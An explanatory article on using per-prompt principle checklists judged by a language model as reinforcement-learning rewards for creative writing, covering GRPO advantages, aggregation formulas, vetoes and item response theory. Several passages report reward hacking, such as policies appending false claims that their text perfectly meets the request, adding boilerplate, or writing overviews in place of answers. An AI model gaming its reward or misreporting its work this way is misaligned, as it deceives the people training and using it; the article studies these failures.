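# Principle checklists as reward signals for creative writing by language models, and where they fail

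## Why can creative writing not be rewarded the way mathematics is?

A large language model is a program that produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. It first learns from a large body of existing text which tokens tend to follow which. Developers then usually add reinforcement learning, in which the model writes text, some procedure grades it, and the training software adjusts the model to make high-scoring text more likely. The grade is called the reward. For a mathematics problem, a short program can compute the reward by checking the answer. No such program exists for a story or a poem, so developers have a second language model judge the text against a list of principles, then convert its judgments into a number. Wolfe, in *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*, counts training on such lists among the most popular topics in current AI research.

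### The training loop

The model under training is the policy. In one common recipe, Group Relative Policy Optimization, the policy receives a prompt and samples a group of drafts, which differ because sampling involves chance. Each draft gets a reward. The software then compares that reward with the group's average, and it makes the drafts above the average more likely and the drafts below it less likely. How hard it pushes depends on the advantage, which is the draft's reward minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation (a measure of how widely the rewards spread):

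A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

Here G is the number of drafts and r_i is the reward of draft i. If every draft in a group received the same reward, the denominator would be zero, so *OR Else* (2026), a paper on this family of methods, adds a small constant to it.

*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) sampled 16 answers to each of 32 questions at every training step. Suppose 4 of the 16 answers to a question are right and earn 1, while the other 12 earn −1. The mean is −0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.87. Each right answer therefore has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58, so training strongly reinforces a rare success. If all 16 answers are wrong, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that question.

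When work such as prose is graded on a scale, dividing by the standard deviation discards the size of the differences between rewards. Four stories with rewards of 0.60, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.80 get advantages of −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41. Four stories with rewards of 0.69, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.71 get the same advantages, although their rewards differ by a tenth as much. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the same bias for right-or-wrong questions, where the standard deviation shrinks and the advantages grow when nearly all the answers are right or nearly all are wrong. It also points out that every token in a draft gets the same advantage. A story with one fine paragraph and nine dull ones is therefore reinforced or discouraged as a whole.

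Most versions of the recipe also limit how far a single step can move the policy and penalize drift from a reference copy of the model. Neither safeguard affects whether the reward was right.

### What a rule can check

For mathematics the reward itself is almost trivial. Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Writing-Zero*, write it as a function of the policy's answer ŷ and the known correct answer y:

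R(ŷ, y) = 1 if ŷ is equivalent to y, and −1 otherwise

A program that applies such a test is a rule-based verifier. DeepSeek-AI had the policy put its final answer in a box, where a program could find it, and ran its code against test cases. The policy was rewarded only for passing these checks and, with equal weight, for correct formatting. Its score on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The developers kept learned reward models out of this stage because they had observed that such models are prone to reward hacking, in which the policy raises its measured reward without doing better work.

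The same function can't be written for a story ŷ, because there is no reference story y that every good answer must match, and no settled meaning of "equivalent" for two stories. A program can check features such as the word count, the presence of a named character or the fourteen lines of a sonnet, but a worthless sonnet can pass all of these checks. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) argues more generally that rewarding only what a program can verify limits learning to exact correctness and format, and leaves out qualities such as style.

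DeepSeek-AI's experience gives little support to the idea that training a model hard on mathematics also improves its writing. The version of its model trained with rule-based rewards alone had limited ability in writing and open-domain question answering, so the developers added further training stages to fix this.

Jia and colleagues describe a spectrum, with mathematics and code at one end, questions with less structured answers in the middle, and creative writing and extended dialogue at the other end. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) shows how one developer rewarded responses across this range. The developer used rules to check answers wherever possible. Where the correct answer was free-form text, a reward model checked whether the response matched it. For questions with no definitive answer, such as creative writing, the reward model received only the question and the response.

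Scoring is already difficult in the middle region. Older metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE count the word sequences that a text shares with a reference text, so they penalise good answers that are worded differently. Wolfe notes that such metrics often correlate poorly with human preferences. Tasks at the far end are non-verifiable, meaning that neither a reference answer nor a program can determine whether the output is right. Jia and colleagues quote a Chinese saying, "there is no absolute first place in literary arts". Readers may still agree that one story is better than another, and the first substitute for a rule was based on such agreement.

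### The scalar reward model and its two faults

If people can compare texts that they cannot score, a developer can collect comparisons and train a model to predict them. OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) set the pattern. About 40 contractors supplied the human data, much of it by ranking between four and nine responses to the same prompt (one sample prompt was "Write a story about a wise frog"). The researchers broke each ranking into pairs and trained a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single number, a scalar. They fitted the numbers so that the difference between two rewards predicts which response a person prefers:

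P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

The function σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1. Equal rewards mean even odds, and if A's reward is higher by 1, about 73% of people would prefer A. The trained model then replaces the contractors during reinforcement learning.

Contractors preferred the resulting model's outputs to the original GPT-3's about 85% of the time, but the method has two well-known faults.

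A reward model trained on human preferences scores a story without giving reasons. If one story scores 2.3 and another 1.9, the scores don't show whether the difference comes from the dialogue, the ending or merely the length. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, call such signals opaque for this reason. The opacity also makes mistakes expensive to fix, because what the developer wants exists only as a pattern across thousands of labels. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, report that some of their annotators, when ranking replies to people who mentioned self-harm, favoured those with a US hotline number, which is useless to people elsewhere. To correct a preference like that, a developer often has to relabel old data or collect new data.

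The other fault is that the policy can game it. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect with an artificial set-up, since human labels cost too much. A large "gold" reward model played the part of the human judges. Smaller reward models learned from its preferences, and the policy trained against the smaller ones. At first the gold score rose along with the score in training. Then it fell, while the score in training kept climbing. For reinforcement learning the gold score followed the curve

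R(d) = d(α − β log d)

where d grows as the policy moves away from its starting point, and α and β are constants fitted to the data. The second term eventually wins. Larger reward models and more preference data gave better gold scores, but they did not abolish the decline. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines over-optimization by this declining stretch, in which more of the measured reward means strictly less of the true one.

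The exact curve deserves some caution because a model stood in for human judges, but the pattern also appears in practice. In the last stage of training DeepSeek-R1, the developers used a preference-based reward for general requests, but only for the final 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer exposure could lead to reward hacking. In creative writing, Jia and colleagues report that policies trained on human preferences often append long explanations of how perfectly the text meets the user's request, even when it does not.

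### A judge that writes out its assessment

Given a draft and some instructions, a language model can also write an assessment followed by a verdict or score, which the training software uses as the reward. A model in this role is called a generative reward model, or simply a judge. A scalar reward model computes its score directly, without writing an assessment first. Wolfe reports that asking for an explanation before the score makes the score more accurate.

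Written assessments make the reward more transparent, because a developer who finds an odd score can read the assessment beside it. It is less certain that they make the reward safer. The judge is still a model with known weaknesses, such as favouring longer answers, and the policy will find those weaknesses if exploiting them raises its reward. The scores also depend heavily on the judge's instructions. A judge asked only for a mark out of ten has to decide what good writing is, and decide again for every draft, which is why there is interest in giving it principles.

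### From sixteen principles to a checklist for each prompt

The idea came from work on harmful content. For *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic wrote 16 principles in plain English. For each comparison, they gave a language model a prompt, two responses and one principle drawn at random, and asked it to pick the better response. Under one principle, the better response was the one that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". They trained a preference model on about 183,000 of these comparisons and about 135,000 human comparisons of helpfulness, then used its scores as the reward. The principles were open to inspection, but the policy still received only a single number with no explanation. With too much training, the policy added boilerplate such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to its replies to hostile prompts. Bai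 and colleagues expected that the same method could change a model's writing style and tone, but they did not test this.

Mu and colleagues at OpenAI objected that general principles leave the judge too much discretion. A judge told to choose the less harmful response must decide what counts as harm. They broke their safety policy into small propositions that are either true or false of a response, such as that it contains a short apology or uses judgmental language. A language model estimated the probability that each proposition was true. The researchers then added a weighted sum of these estimates directly to the reward, with no preference model in between. The approach needs a capable judge. The largest judge they tried agreed with the researchers' own labels 93.6% of the time, and the smallest only 43.8%. On a combined measure of safety and usefulness, the method scored 97.1, compared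 with 91.7 for a baseline built on human feedback. The work concerned when and how a chatbot should refuse, which a company can specify quite precisely.

Stories are harder to score with a fixed list, because what one prompt calls for may be wrong for the next. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* took the step that matters most for stories by using a separate list for each instruction. Each list consists of yes/no questions, and a response is acceptable only if the answer to every question is yes. The researchers had a language model write lists for 130,000 instructions from real conversations with chatbots, and used the resulting scores to choose which of two responses a small model should learn to prefer. The trained model improved on all five benchmarks in the study, while two ready-made reward models raised some scores and lowered others. However, one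 of those reward models beat the checklists by a wide margin on AlpacaEval, a test of general assistance. The result supports using checklists for instruction following but is only suggestive for fiction, because none of the five benchmarks measures literary quality.

In the same year, *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) applied per-prompt lists of criteria to medical and scientific questions. Commercial developers have since applied the idea to more open-ended text. Shan and Shao cite the developers of GLM-5, whose criteria for chat and role-playing data include expressiveness, creativity and coherence. Shan and Shao add that companies often document such practices only in part.

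The vocabulary is not settled, as Shan and Shao admit. They use "constitution" for a set of standards written before any prompt is known, and "rubric" for those standards adapted to a particular prompt. Similarly, a principle here is a general statement about good work, such as "an ending should follow from what came before". A criterion is a principle made specific enough to judge a given text. For a story about a lighthouse keeper who receives a letter, a criterion might be that the keeper's last decision follows from what the letter revealed. A checklist, which many papers call a rubric, is the full set of criteria for one prompt, often with a weight on each.

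Criteria also differ in form. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) separates analytic criteria, which score each dimension (say, seven for dialogue and five for pacing), from atomic criteria, which allow only yes or no. Atomic criteria are easier to check, and for a safety policy or a word limit, a yes or no may lose no information. But in the lighthouse story, somebody has to decide what "follow from" means before the judge can answer, and a clumsy ending may well earn the same yes as a superb one.

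## How does a list of principles become one reward number?

To turn a checklist into a reward, developers usually assign points to each criterion. The reward is the share of the available points that the draft earns. Several choices in this calculation change what the policy learns.

### A worked example

Suppose the prompt asks for a story of 800 to 1,000 words about a lighthouse keeper. Its checklist has seven criteria. Six describe things the story should do, and each has a weight of 1 or 2 according to its importance. The seventh describes a fault, the use of stock phrases, and has a weight of −1. The policy samples four drafts, and the judge returns these verdicts:

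| Criterion | Weight | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has 800 to 1,000 words | 1 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Keeps to the second person throughout | 2 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Contains no dialogue | 1 | yes | no | yes | no |
| Leaves the ending unresolved | 2 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Shows the keeper's motive through action | 2 | no | yes | yes | no |
| Has a sensory image that matters to the plot | 1 | yes | yes | yes | no |
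| Uses stock phrases | −1 | no | no | no | yes |
| **Reward** | | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| **Advantage** | | +0.33 | +1.00 | +0.33 | −1.67 |

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give the formula behind the reward row, which they use for medical and scientific questions:

R = [ Σ w_k g_k (over criteria with w_k > 0) + Σ |w_k| (1 − g_k) (over criteria with w_k < 0) ] / Σ |w_k| (over all criteria)

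Here w_k is the weight of criterion k, and g_k is 1 if the judge finds that the criterion holds and 0 if it does not. The first sum adds the points for merits that are present, and the second adds the points for faults that are avoided. The denominator is the sum of the absolute values of all the weights, so the result, called the satisfied share, lies between 0 and 1.

The weights in the example add up to 10. Draft A loses 2 points because the keeper's motive never shows in anything the keeper does, so it scores 8 out of 10. B loses 1 point for a line of dialogue, and C loses 2 for tying up the ending. D loses 5 for its dialogue, missing motive, missing image and stock phrases.

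*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) describes checklists as a drop-in replacement for other rewards, and the four rewards here go into the advantage formula like any others. Their mean is 0.75 and their standard deviation is 0.15, so training reinforces B, discourages D, and encourages A and C only a fifth as strongly as it discourages D.

Drafts A and C have different faults but get the same reward, 0.8. The judge's verdicts show which fault each draft has, but the policy is trained only on the total. Over many groups, the policy can still learn that motive matters, because a draft that shows the motive scores 0.2 higher than an otherwise equal draft that doesn't. This learning is slow because it depends on averaging, even though the information was in the judge's verdicts from the start.

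*Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), an open-source framework for scoring with checklists, handles faults differently. It subtracts the penalties, divides by the positive weights alone and limits the result to between 0 and 1. The four drafts would then score 0.78, 0.89, 0.78 and 0.44. Their advantages would be the same as before, because one set of rewards is a multiple of the other plus a constant, and the advantage formula removes both. The two formulas can lead to different advantages only when a score is cut off. A draft that meets none of the positive criteria scores 0 under the *Autorubric* formula whether or not it uses stock phrases, while the satisfied share gives it 0.1 for avoiding them. That could matter for a weak policy early in training.

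### Yes, no or somewhere between

With yes-or-no verdicts, the lighthouse reward changes in steps of 0.1. A developer can instead ask the judge to grade each item. *Writer-R1* (2026) does this for writing and divides the sum of the item scores by the highest possible total. Shan and Shao see written descriptions of several performance levels as a middle ground between yes-or-no checklists and free-text critiques, which are expressive but hard to turn into a number.

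Finer grades leave more room for small disagreements. Rao and Callison-Burch tested a judge on 100 synthetic chatbot conversations. It matched the reference label 87% of the time on factual accuracy, the only yes-or-no criterion. On four graded criteria, including helpfulness and naturalness, it matched the label exactly 38–58% of the time and was within one step 85–93% of the time. Because the test had only one yes-or-no criterion, the gap may come from the subject matter rather than the format, and the researchers decline to rank the formats. A one-step error on a five-level scale also changes the reward by only a quarter of the criterion's weight, whereas a wrong yes-or-no answer changes it by the full weight.

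A third option takes a graded score from a yes-or-no question. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares the probabilities that the judge assigns to "Yes" and "No" as its next word:

p = σ(log P(Yes) − log P(No))

If "Yes" is 1.5 times as likely as "No", p is 0.6, and a criterion with a weight of 2 earns 1.2 points. This number measures how sure the judge is, which may differ from how well the draft meets the criterion. A judge could be quite certain that a motive is present but thin. The method also loses the written assessment that made judges attractive.

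### One request or seven

The judge can assess the criteria one at a time or all together. For the lighthouse group, assessing them separately takes 28 calls, and assessing them together takes 4. The argument for separate calls comes from research on human raters, who tend to let one strong impression influence all their marks (the halo effect). A judge that has just rated a draft's imagery highly may also rate its ending higher. *Autorubric* therefore sends each criterion separately by default.

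In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), Rao and Callison-Burch report that judging each criterion in a separate call multiplies the requests by the number of criteria but raises the cost far less. *Autorubric* lowers the cost with prompt caching, which reuses the computation for text that requests share. In a small training run on instruction following, with about seven criteria per prompt, its judge cost around $12 for 50 steps. The comparison in *Decision Models* covered chatbot replies, learners' essays and dialogue, among other texts. Its main conclusions about how well different judges perform held whether the criteria were judged separately or together. The halo effect is a reasonable worry, but this comparison gives little reason to expect separate calls to change the results much.

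### A fixed sum or an overall mark

*Rubrics as Rewards* compares two ways to turn a checklist into one reward number. In explicit aggregation, the judge rules on each criterion and a program computes the weighted share of criteria met. In implicit aggregation, the judge reads the whole checklist and gives a single score from 1 to 10, with no formula for how much each criterion counts. The software then rescales that score to between 0 and 1.

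The researchers built two sets of about 20,000 prompts each, one medical and one scientific. For every prompt, a language model with access to a reference answer wrote between 7 and 20 criteria and labelled each one essential, important, optional or a pitfall. For explicit aggregation the researchers assigned these labels weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9. They worded the pitfalls positively ("The response avoids misinformation"), so that every weight could be positive. The formula then reduces to

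r = Σ w_j c_j / Σ w_j

where c_j is 1 if the response meets criterion j and 0 if not. The right-or-wrong reward for mathematics is the special case with one criterion. The policy was Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. It wrote 16 responses to each prompt, and GPT-4o mini judged them. As a baseline, the same judge rated responses from 1 to 10 without seeing any checklist.

Scale AI, the company behind the work, first reported the main result on 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a medical benchmark with criteria written by physicians. The policy trained with implicit aggregation scored 0.3194, 28% higher than the 0.2489 scored by the policy trained on plain ratings. The published version of *Rubrics as Rewards* instead reports gains over plain ratings of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. In a further experiment that used other HealthBench conversations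 for training, the corresponding scores were 35.9% and 23.9%.

GPT-4o mini supplied the rewards and also graded the HealthBench answers, so part of the gain there may come from fitting the way that model grades. The gain is much smaller on GPQA-Diamond, which avoids this problem because its answers are fixed. The experiments also cover only medicine and science, where a reference answer exists and a model can turn it into criteria. They show that a checklist can beat a bare rating as a training signal in those fields, but not whether it can for stories.

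Implicit aggregation did best overall, and the researchers describe fixed weights as potentially brittle. This is possibly because a judge can decide how much each criterion matters in each story. A missing motive might ruin one lighthouse story and hardly matter in another, but a fixed sum deducts 2 points from both. The explicit sum is easier to inspect, because a developer can trace a score of 0.8 to the criterion that lowered it. An overall mark is partly opaque, like the output of a scalar reward model. Overall marks may also cluster around one value. Rao and Callison-Burch note that models asked for direct scores can settle on a single value, such as 3 out of 5. If the judge gave A, B and C an 8 and D a 5, training would no longer favour B over A and C.

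The exact weights seem to matter less than one might expect. In another HealthBench experiment, *Rubrics as Rewards* found that removing the importance labels raised the score from 37.2% to 38.8%, while keeping only the essential criteria lowered it to 34.9%. But weights can still change the ranking within a single group. With equal weights, draft B would lose its lead and tie with A and C at 6 out of 7.

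### Trading one criterion for another

A more serious weakness of the sum is that its points are interchangeable. An unresolved ending earns 2 points, and so do a sensory image and the absence of dialogue together. A policy that can't write an unresolved ending can make up the points elsewhere, probably with whatever is easiest. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) argues that this substitution is the main defect of checklist rewards.

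To test the argument, the researchers trained the same small model (Qwen3-4B) on the same medical criteria and changed only how they combined the verdicts. They then scored its answers on physician-written criteria that were not used in training. Training with the plain sum gave a score of 26.0, and training with an overall mark for the whole checklist gave 36.7. Sorting the criteria into groups, and giving credit for a group only when all its criteria held, gave 34.9. The researchers' full method, which also rewrites each group and adds a condition that voids it, reached 36.8. A version with four levels of credit per group did about as well, at 36.3, so strict all-or-nothing scoring doesn't appear to be the cause of the improvement. In all the better methods, no criterion earns points entirely on its own. Every version still scored well below the untrained model's 54.1, so changing the aggregation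 recovered only part of the loss from training.

The same paper also tested creative writing, where the plain sum did no such harm. On the Creative-v3 benchmark, the small model rose from 27.9 without training to 35.0 with the sum and 37.7 with the full method. The sum therefore added 7.1 points, and refining it added another 2.7. The researchers warn that scores on a single benchmark vary considerably between training runs. These results make the case against adding up points weaker for fiction than for medical advice, where one decision can outweigh everything else in the answer.

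With grouping, improving on one principle raises the expected reward more when the policy already satisfies the rest of the group reliably. Suppose the lighthouse checklist is split into three groups, with length, person and dialogue worth 4 points, ending and motive worth 4, and image and stock phrases worth 2. Under the plain sum, raising the chance of meeting the word limit by ten percentage points always adds 0.01 to the expected reward. Under grouping, the same improvement adds about 0.032 if the policy meets the second-person and no-dialogue requirements 90% of the time each, independently of each other. If it meets each only 20% of the time, the gain is under 0.002.

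This scoring loses detail. A, B and C each break one group and would all score 0.6, while D breaks all three and scores 0. Training would still discourage D, but it would no longer reward B more than A, even though B's fault is smaller.

A veto goes further and lets one failure cancel the whole reward. *CARE* (2026) reserves it for criteria that it adds to block gaming. It multiplies the ordinary reward r by the verdicts on those criteria:

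r_veto = r × Π s_j

Each s_j is 1 or 0, so a single violation makes the product zero. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) applies a similar gate to essential criteria but is less strict. The reward drops to zero if a response scores below 0.5 on any essential criterion, or if it only partly meets two or more of them. Additional criteria refine the score of a response that passes the gate.

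In the lighthouse group, making the unresolved ending a veto changes the advantage of every draft, because advantages are relative. C's score falls from 0.8 to 0, and the advantages of A, B, C and D become 0.71, 1.00, −1.57 and −0.14. Training now strongly discourages C, a good story with the wrong ending. It barely discourages D, which fails on half the points, because C's zero lowers the mean and raises the standard deviation.

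### Groups in which every draft ties

If the developer put all seven criteria into one group, each of the four drafts would fail at least one and score 0. With all the scores tied, the policy would learn nothing from the prompt, just as it learns nothing from a mathematics question it always gets wrong. In the medical experiments of *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, merging all the criteria into one all-or-nothing item left about two thirds of the response groups tied.

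For this reason, partial credit is one of the main attractions of a checklist. *Reward and Guidance through Rubrics* (2025) compared three rewards on reasoning tasks. A pass-or-fail reward gave so many zeros that most groups carried no information. Overall ratings gave more information but were noisy, and checklist scores led to the steadiest improvement. For agents that search for answers, *ARBOR* (2026) found that adding checklist scores separated the attempts in 32–42% of the groups that had tied on outcome alone. The scores helped most where every attempt had failed, because the judge could still credit a more promising search.

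Checklists also produce ties, usually because every response scores well. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) examined groups of responses with identical rewards during training on technical questions, whose criteria include equations and expected values. Every response scored at least 0.8 in 95.5% of these groups, and 0.2 or less in only 2.2%. The policy had learned to meet the criteria, so they no longer separated its responses.

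On the lighthouse checklist, 3 of the 10 points already fail to distinguish between the four drafts, because all of them have the right length and keep to the second person. As the policy improves, all drafts will meet more of the criteria, until a routine story and an excellent one both score 1.0.

*RuACT* (2026) splits a criterion that every draft meets into narrower ones. A language model is given the prompt and the original criterion, but not the drafts, and proposes "child" criteria. For a criterion about the second person, it might propose checking whether addressing the reader as "you" makes the reader share the keeper's guilt. The software tests the proposals on the current drafts and keeps up to three that some drafts meet and others fail. The child criteria divide the original criterion's weight, so the second person still can't be worth more than 2 points.

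This restores a difference between the drafts, but the selection rule checks only whether a new criterion divides the group. Whether that difference reflects literary merit depends on the model that proposed the criterion.

### The objection from difficulty

Even when the drafts differ, a point total can mislead, because a criterion's weight reflects how important somebody considers it, not how hard it is to meet. Revealing a motive through action shows more about a writer than staying within a word limit does. Exams have the same problem when one student solves the hard questions and another gets the same total by solving the easy ones.

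Item response theory, a branch of statistics developed for testing, addresses this by estimating ability from the pattern of right and wrong answers. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, apply it to checklists. They treat each criterion as an exam question and each draft as a candidate:

P(criterion met) = Φ(a(z − b))

Here z is the quality of the draft, b is the difficulty of the criterion, and a is its discrimination, or how sharply it separates good drafts from poor ones. The function Φ, the cumulative normal curve, rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half at zero, so a draft whose quality equals the difficulty has an even chance of meeting the criterion. The software finds the z that best fits the draft's verdicts, assuming at the start that most drafts lie near an average of zero. That value replaces the share of criteria satisfied as the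 reward. A small network predicts a and b from the wording of the prompt and the criterion, and training keeps adjusting the network because criteria become easier as the policy improves.

The method gives surprising verdicts the most influence. If a draft of a certain quality has a 10% chance of meeting a criterion, success moves the estimate nine times as strongly as failure would. If the chance is 90%, failure moves it nine times as strongly as success would. This depends on the choice of curve. Yazdani and colleagues prove that with the logistic function, the σ of the earlier formulas, the ranking of drafts depends only on the total discrimination of the criteria they meet, so difficulty has no effect and the ranking is the same as a weighted sum would give. They also prove that, with the normal curve, no fixed set of points extracts the most information at every level of quality if two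 criteria differ in difficulty or discrimination.

Drafts A and C, which tied at 0.8, get different rewards under this method. Suppose all seven criteria discriminate equally, six of them have difficulty 0, and showing the motive has difficulty 3 (on a scale where the spread of quality is 1). C, which shows the motive but resolves the ending, then gets a reward of about 1.30, and A gets about 1.21. If the motive has difficulty 2 instead, A scores slightly higher even though C still meets the harder criterion, because C's success is less surprising and its failure on an easy criterion counts for more.

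It also discards the original weights. With the motive at difficulty 3, drafts B and C both get 1.30 because each meets the hard criterion and misses one easy one. Making the ending count twice as much as the dialogue has no effect, which a developer who set those weights deliberately may not welcome. The model measures only how much a verdict reveals about general quality, not how much the reader cares about that criterion.

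The gains are modest. Across four sets of prompts, three of them medical or scientific, a small model (Qwen3.5-4B) trained with Yazdani and colleagues' method met an average of 1.7 percentage points more of the criteria than the same model trained on the plain sum. A simpler method, which keeps the weighted sum but adjusts each weight according to how much the drafts differ on that criterion, achieved about half that gain. Their method's advantage over the plain sum was larger on the harder medical and scientific criteria, between 2.8 and 5.6 points. With two other models, the overall difference was close to zero (−0.2 and +0.1 points). Each result comes from a single training run.

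The practical benefits may be easier to defend. Among pairs of responses that met the same number of criteria, the method gave the two responses different scores in 83% of medical pairs and 39% of scientific pairs. It also indicates which criteria are worth checking, since a verdict the software can already predict adds little. When the judge checked only half the criteria, chosen this way, the trained model came within 0.1 points of one trained on the plain sum of all the criteria. Judging was the slowest stage the researchers measured, and checking half the criteria shortened each training step by about a quarter on the medical and scientific prompts.

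The model is based on the assumption that a checklist measures one underlying quality, and that a better draft is more likely to meet every criterion. This is plausible for a medical answer but less so for fiction. The ban on dialogue in the lighthouse prompt, for example, is simply an instruction, and a better storyteller is no more likely to leave dialogue out. Some criteria may also conflict, as when the action that reveals the keeper's motive also settles the ending. Yazdani and colleagues limit their claims to checklists whose criteria all reflect one shared quality, and suggest that lists with explicit trade-offs may need several quality scales.

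## Who writes the principles, and how specific should they be?

What the policy learns depends heavily on who writes the checklist, even though the reward formulas work the same way regardless. A quality missing from the checklist adds nothing to the reward, however carefully the judge reads, unless the developer revises the checklist during training. Criteria usually come from human experts, one fixed list for all prompts, a model that reads only the prompt, or a model that also reads drafts of differing quality.

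### Experts and fixed lists

*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how much work expert criteria take. For each prompt, two annotators independently wrote 2 to 10 yes-or-no checks without seeing any response, and a senior reviewer merged their lists. By this method, a training set of 19,000 prompts would need 38,000 lists and 19,000 reviews.

Human-written criteria do make judges more accurate. The researchers asked judges to pick the better response in 1,147 pairs from chat, coding, science and other fields. They chose difficult pairs, such as those where the worse response was much longer or better formatted. Most judges without a checklist did no better than guessing. Judges that wrote their own criteria were right about 58% of the time, and using human criteria instead added roughly 27 percentage points. Models were good at checking explicit instructions but often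 failed to list requirements that a prompt only implied. For example, a walking tour for elderly people needs rest breaks even if nobody asks for them.

The gap would probably be smaller for ordinary pairs, and the fields tested did not include fiction. The reviewer also kept only the criteria both annotators could support and removed subjective ones. That is sensible for a coding question, but for a story it could remove whatever only one reader noticed, which may be the most interesting item on either list.

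A fixed list takes almost no effort because a developer writes it only once. It can include a general criterion, such as a coherent ending, but not one specific to a single story, such as whether a lighthouse keeper's last decision follows from a letter. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* tested a fixed list of four qualities: instruction following, helpfulness, truthfulness and honesty. Training a small model on ratings of these qualities lowered its average on IFEval, a test of mostly formal instructions, from 77.3 to 74.6. Training it instead on a separate checklist for each prompt raised the average to 78.6.

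### A model that sees only the prompt

The easiest way to get specific criteria is to ask a language model for them. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) uses a typical instruction of this kind as a baseline. The model identifies the task and its constraints, sketches what a strong answer needs, and writes 4 to 7 questions that can be checked separately. This takes one call per prompt and no human labels.

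Criteria that a model writes for itself can be worse than none. In *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o choose the better of two answers to hard questions in fields such as mathematics and coding. It was right 55.6% of the time unaided and 42.9% with criteria it had written from the prompt alone. Its agreement with 10,200 human choices between chatbot answers also fell, from 67.1% to 55.2%. The researchers attribute the declines to generic criteria distracting the judge.

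Model-written criteria also tend to be lenient. In *PanCanBench* (2026), a test of medical answers about pancreatic cancer, replacing human-curated criteria with AI-generated ones raised the average score of 22 models by 17.9 points, and the best model reached 95.2%. The ranking hardly changed, with 18 models moving by one place or less. Lenient criteria would therefore be good enough for ranking models, but they would make a poorer reward, because when all drafts score near the maximum, the scores differ too little to reinforce the better ones.

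A few expert lists can help a model write criteria for new questions. In *RubricRAG*, Dhole and Agichtein (2026) found that a model asked for medical criteria without examples reproduced physicians' lists poorly. It did better when first shown lists that physicians had written for similar questions.

### A model that sees good and bad drafts

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models* counts something as a requirement if a response would fail without it. Four small models of different sizes wrote drafts, then a much larger one, Qwen2.5-72B, listed the ways the drafts could fail and rated the importance of each item on the list from 0 to 100.

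The researchers compared these draft-based lists with prompt-only lists by hand for 50 instructions. They preferred the draft-based list for 56% of them and the prompt-only list for 38%. The clearest improvement was in whether each item tested a single thing (90% against 68%). The researchers judged the draft-based lists more comprehensive, but GPT-4o rated them less comprehensive across 500 instructions. A list built from observed failures may well miss a failure that appears in none of the drafts.

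Draft-based lists also gave better results in training. The small model's IFEval average was 78.6 with draft-based lists, as reported above, and 76.9 with prompt-only lists, which was slightly below its score before training. On FollowBench, another test of instruction following, the share of responses that met every constraint rose from 71.4% to 72.8% with prompt-only lists and to 75.3% with draft-based ones.

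The judge scored each checklist item from 0 to 100, and the researchers averaged 25 sampled scores per item to reduce noise. If a program could check the item exactly, they averaged its result with the judge's score. They then combined the item scores in a weighted average and trained the policy only on the 40% of response pairs that differed most on at least one item. In one example, the request was for a Spanish translation and the response was gibberish in several scripts. The program passed it as Spanish and a judge without a checklist gave it full marks, but the judge with the checklist gave it 0.

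Grading all the pairs took about four days on eight high-end processors. Sampling 5 marks instead of 25 cut the time by 55%, but the trained model then did worse on constraints about content and situation.

In early runs, the policy sometimes wrote an overview of the response instead of the response itself. The researchers therefore added one fixed item to every list, with the maximum weight, even though the method was designed to replace fixed lists. The item requires the response to address the request directly, avoid off-topic material, and suit its context.

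The study also shows that a score's accuracy in predicting preferences, which is how researchers usually measure checklists, is an imperfect guide to how well it will work as a reward. On RewardBench, which tests whether a score predicts which answer is better, the checklists did worse than a specialised reward model (80.7 against 89.9 on difficult chat). But training on the checklists raised the policy's scores on IFEval and FollowBench, while training on the reward model lowered them.

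### Writer-R1: a checklist for each writing request

*Writer-R1*, from Renmin University of China, applies per-prompt checklists to writing. Its constructor, the model Qwen3-32B, sees only the request but works in three steps:

1. It proposes 15 to 20 candidate dimensions of quality, each with a reason and the evidence that would show it. At least half must be specific to the request.
2. It merges them into 5 to 8. For the lighthouse story, "the letter's effect on the keeper" and "the keeper's motivation" might become one dimension.
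3. For each dimension, it describes 5 to 8 levels of performance, from clear failure to full success. Each level covers two consecutive scores, such as 1–2 or 3–4.

A dimension with eight levels can contribute up to 16 points to the reward and one with five levels up to 10, so the longer scale counts 1.6 times as much. The difference comes from how many levels the constructor described, whether or not anyone decided that the dimension matters more.

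The researchers again used Qwen3-32B to expand 6,000 existing writing prompts to 19,000. The model wrote five responses to each of about 15,000 of these prompts, and the policy learned to imitate the one that scored highest on the checklist. The researchers used the remaining 4,000 or so prompts for reinforcement learning, with Qwen3-32B as the judge.

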